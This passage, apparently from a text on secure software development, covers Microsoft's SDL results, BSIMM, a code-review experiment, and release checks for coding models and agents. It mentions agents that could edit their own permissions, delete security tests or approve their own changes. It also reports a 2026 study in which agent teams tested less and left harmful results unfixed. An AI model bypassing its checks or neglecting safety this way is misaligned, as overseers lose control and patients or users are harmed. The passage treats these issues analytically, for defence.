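Microsoft was also adding protections that make flaws harder to exploit, as Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP* describes. One of these, data execution prevention, stops the processor from running code an attacker has placed in memory meant for data. The flaw remains, but it may get a lower severity rating and so drop out of a count of serious vulnerabilities.

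Some of the improvement came from turning features off. Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's web server, IIS 6, had only one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that Windows didn't install by default. The Final Security Review had strongly influenced those default settings. This is a success for the lifecycle, but it doesn't show that programmers were writing safer code.

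Attackers and researchers may also have paid less attention to the newer products. One critic told SC Magazine that he knew of no businesses using Vista and that malware writers therefore had no reason to target it. John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner considered Vista a major improvement over XP, but argued in Computerworld that the number of flaws mattered less than which ones attackers were using and how hard they were to patch.

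Krebs on Security (2010) raised a similar objection to a list that ranked Google's Chrome browser worst because it had 76 reported flaws. It argued that Adobe's products belonged at the top because attackers targeted them constantly and customers more often had to wait for a patch while attacks were under way. The number of days users are exposed is a better measure of danger, but it depends on both how fast a company issues patches and how well it writes code.

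Even so, the declines are large and appear in several products, so the lifecycle probably did reduce vulnerabilities. There is no good way to say by how much, or which parts another company should copy first.

### Counting activities instead of flaws

Many companies compare their security programmes using the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which began in 2008. Assessors interview a company's staff and record which security activities the company carries out, such as reviewing code or training suppliers. Synopsys' *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022) covers 125 activities at 130 organizations, and the 2026 edition covers 128 activities at 111 organizations.

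BSIMM records which activities companies carry out, but not whether those activities work. A company could add ten activities, raise its score and release just as many vulnerabilities as before. Black Duck, which now publishes BSIMM, says the model documents activities and doesn't prescribe best practices.

Some companies have "security champions", people in different teams who know about software security and help colleagues with it. Synopsys reports that organizations with a group of champions score about 35% higher than those without one. But a company that cares enough about security to appoint champions probably does many of the other activities the score counts anyway, and the score doesn't include vulnerabilities.

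### What human reviewers miss

Most lifecycles require people to review code, and here there is experimental evidence. For Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 146 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention security at first. Some participants got code open to SQL injection, and others got code that accepted a number without checking its range. Simplified, with the second example invented for illustration, the flaws look like this:

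```java
// SQL injection: the id becomes part of the query
query = "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'";

// Unchecked number: asking for -5 days adds 5 to the balance
balance = balance - requestedDays;
```

After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
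|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws come from failing to check input, but SQL injection looks familiar. A reviewer has to imagine someone entering a negative value to notice the unchecked number. The groups found an ordinary bug in the same code about equally often, so greater care in one group doesn't fully explain the difference.

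After the warning, 20 of the 80 people who had missed the flaw found it. All 80 got the warning, so the second look alone might explain this. However, nobody who had missed the ordinary bug found it the second time, which suggests that the warning changed what people were looking for. Several said they had been checking only whether the code was correct. A security reminder has a similar effect on models.

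Reviewers were more likely to find the flaw in the first review if they often reviewed code or said they considered vulnerabilities while programming. Having taken a security course made no significant difference once the analysis included these and other factors.

Adding reviewers improves detection slowly. If each has a 21% chance of finding the unchecked number and they work independently, there is a 38% chance that at least one of two reviewers will find it, and it takes ten reviewers to raise that chance above 90%. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so even ten might not be enough.

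Studies of real projects differ on how much code review helps security. Braz and colleagues cite research by Thompson and Wagner on more than 3,000 open-source projects, which found that review reduces security bugs. They also cite a study of Google's Chromium browser by Meneely and colleagues that contradicts such findings. One possible reason is that risky changes attract more reviewers, which would make heavily reviewed code look less safe. Another study of Chromium found that only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

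### Release checks for models

A company that develops a model can give it something like a Final Security Review. The company would run the old and new versions on the same programming tasks, attack the resulting programs and compare the results by weakness class. An overall score isn't enough, because new models sometimes bring back weaknesses that their predecessors avoided.

This takes a lot of programs. Suppose the old model's working programs are vulnerable to path traversal 10% of the time and the new model's 20% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of working programs needed from each model is roughly

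7.85 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

Those programs should also come from many different tasks, because a hundred attempts at each of two tasks would satisfy the formula but show little about the rest of the weakness class. With 30 classes, one or two would probably show a significant change by chance, so the developer should repeat the test before acting on a surprising result.

NIST has adapted its framework for companies that develop models. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) recommend retesting a model whenever its developer retrains it or adds new data sources. They also recommend that developers tell users about the model's limitations and set criteria for returning to an earlier version.

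These recommendations mainly concern attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data or stolen weights. They do not specifically include measuring how often the model writes vulnerable code. A developer could reasonably apply them to vulnerable code by treating a tendency to write database queries open to injection as a defect in the model.

Deciding whether to release a new model would still be difficult, because it may be safer overall but worse on one class of vulnerability. Setting release conditions early, as Microsoft does, would help, since a company is more likely to excuse a bad result if it chooses the limit after seeing it. The company could then fix the regression or warn users about it.

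Booth and colleagues mention that documentation could take the form of a system card, which describes a system and often accompanies a new model. To be useful to programmers, a card would need to include the working rate and the conditional vulnerability rate for each class, the same figures for the previous model, and whether the prompts included a request for secure code.

### Reviewing what agents write

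Booth and colleagues assume that an organization should check all code before use, whether a person or a model wrote it. This standard is sensible, but agents can make it much harder to meet. The organizations in the 2022 BSIMM report had one security professional for about every 35 developers. If agents tripled each developer's output, that professional would be responsible for as much code as about 100 developers used to write.

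An organization can rank changes by risk and reserve human review for the riskiest. For example, it might let agents update documentation on their own but require a person to approve any change to login or payment code. Black Duck (2026) reports a 12% increase in the use of risk ranking to decide where model-written code is safe to deploy. It also reports a 10% increase in custom rules for automated review that look for problems specific to such code. These figures come from BSIMM, which tracks the security practices organizations use, so they don't show whether either practice prevented vulnerabilities.

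Risk ranking works only if agents can't bypass their limits. An agent that can edit its own permissions, delete a security test or approve its own change can remove the check without anyone noticing. Booth and colleagues recommend separating environments and giving people and software only the access they need. Their advice is about developing models, but it applies equally well to an agent working on a company's code.

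Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have built AI systems that review code for vulnerabilities, which could relieve human reviewers. How much they help depends on the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable and an AI reviewer detects 80% of them:

| Share of safe changes flagged | Real flaws found | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
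| 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

Usually only a small minority of code changes are vulnerable, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than true ones, and a person has to check them all. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how this happened with vulnerability reports from outsiders. The widely used networking tool cURL stopped paying for such reports after low-quality and AI-assisted submissions overwhelmed the people checking them.

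An AI reviewer can reduce this burden by attacking the code and reporting only flaws it can demonstrate, though it would then miss any it couldn't exploit. It may also miss the same kinds of flaws as the model that wrote the code. A reviewer based on a different model might catch more, but it may need specific instructions to look for flaws that nearly every model introduces, such as log injection.

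### Responsibility in a team of agents

Organizations can also have several agents divide a project and check one another's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether such teams protect safety as well as a single agent does. They compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager split the project among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Anthropic model.

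One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. They couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

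The researchers measured how the agents settled this conflict. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was one to five points. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, though. In the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

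Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did a group chat, or telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The most helpful approach was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. Either measure alone was less reliable.

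Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the complete sepsis system less often than agents working alone, and were less likely to try to fix a harmful result when they found one. Across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for a single agent than for a team. After the researchers accounted for testing, finding harm and attempting a fix, the difference fell to four points. But the language model that classified the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which may have made it more likely to label behaviour as careless in runs that ended badly.

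The same could plausibly happen with vulnerabilities. For example, one agent might write a logger and assume that other code removes line breaks, while the agent that receives messages assumes the logger does it. Each part would look reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that part. But the experiment didn't test this. Its tasks involved a conflict between safety and business goals, with no attacker, and all the models came from one company.

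The safety lead resembles a security champion, except that this agent could rewrite anyone's code. Champions mostly advise and train their colleagues, as Microsoft's security buddies advised product teams. The evidence for the lead is stronger than BSIMM's evidence for champions, because the researchers changed how the team worked and measured what it produced. A comparable experiment with people would give some teams a champion with authority to change code or delay a release, and then count the vulnerabilities in each team's code.
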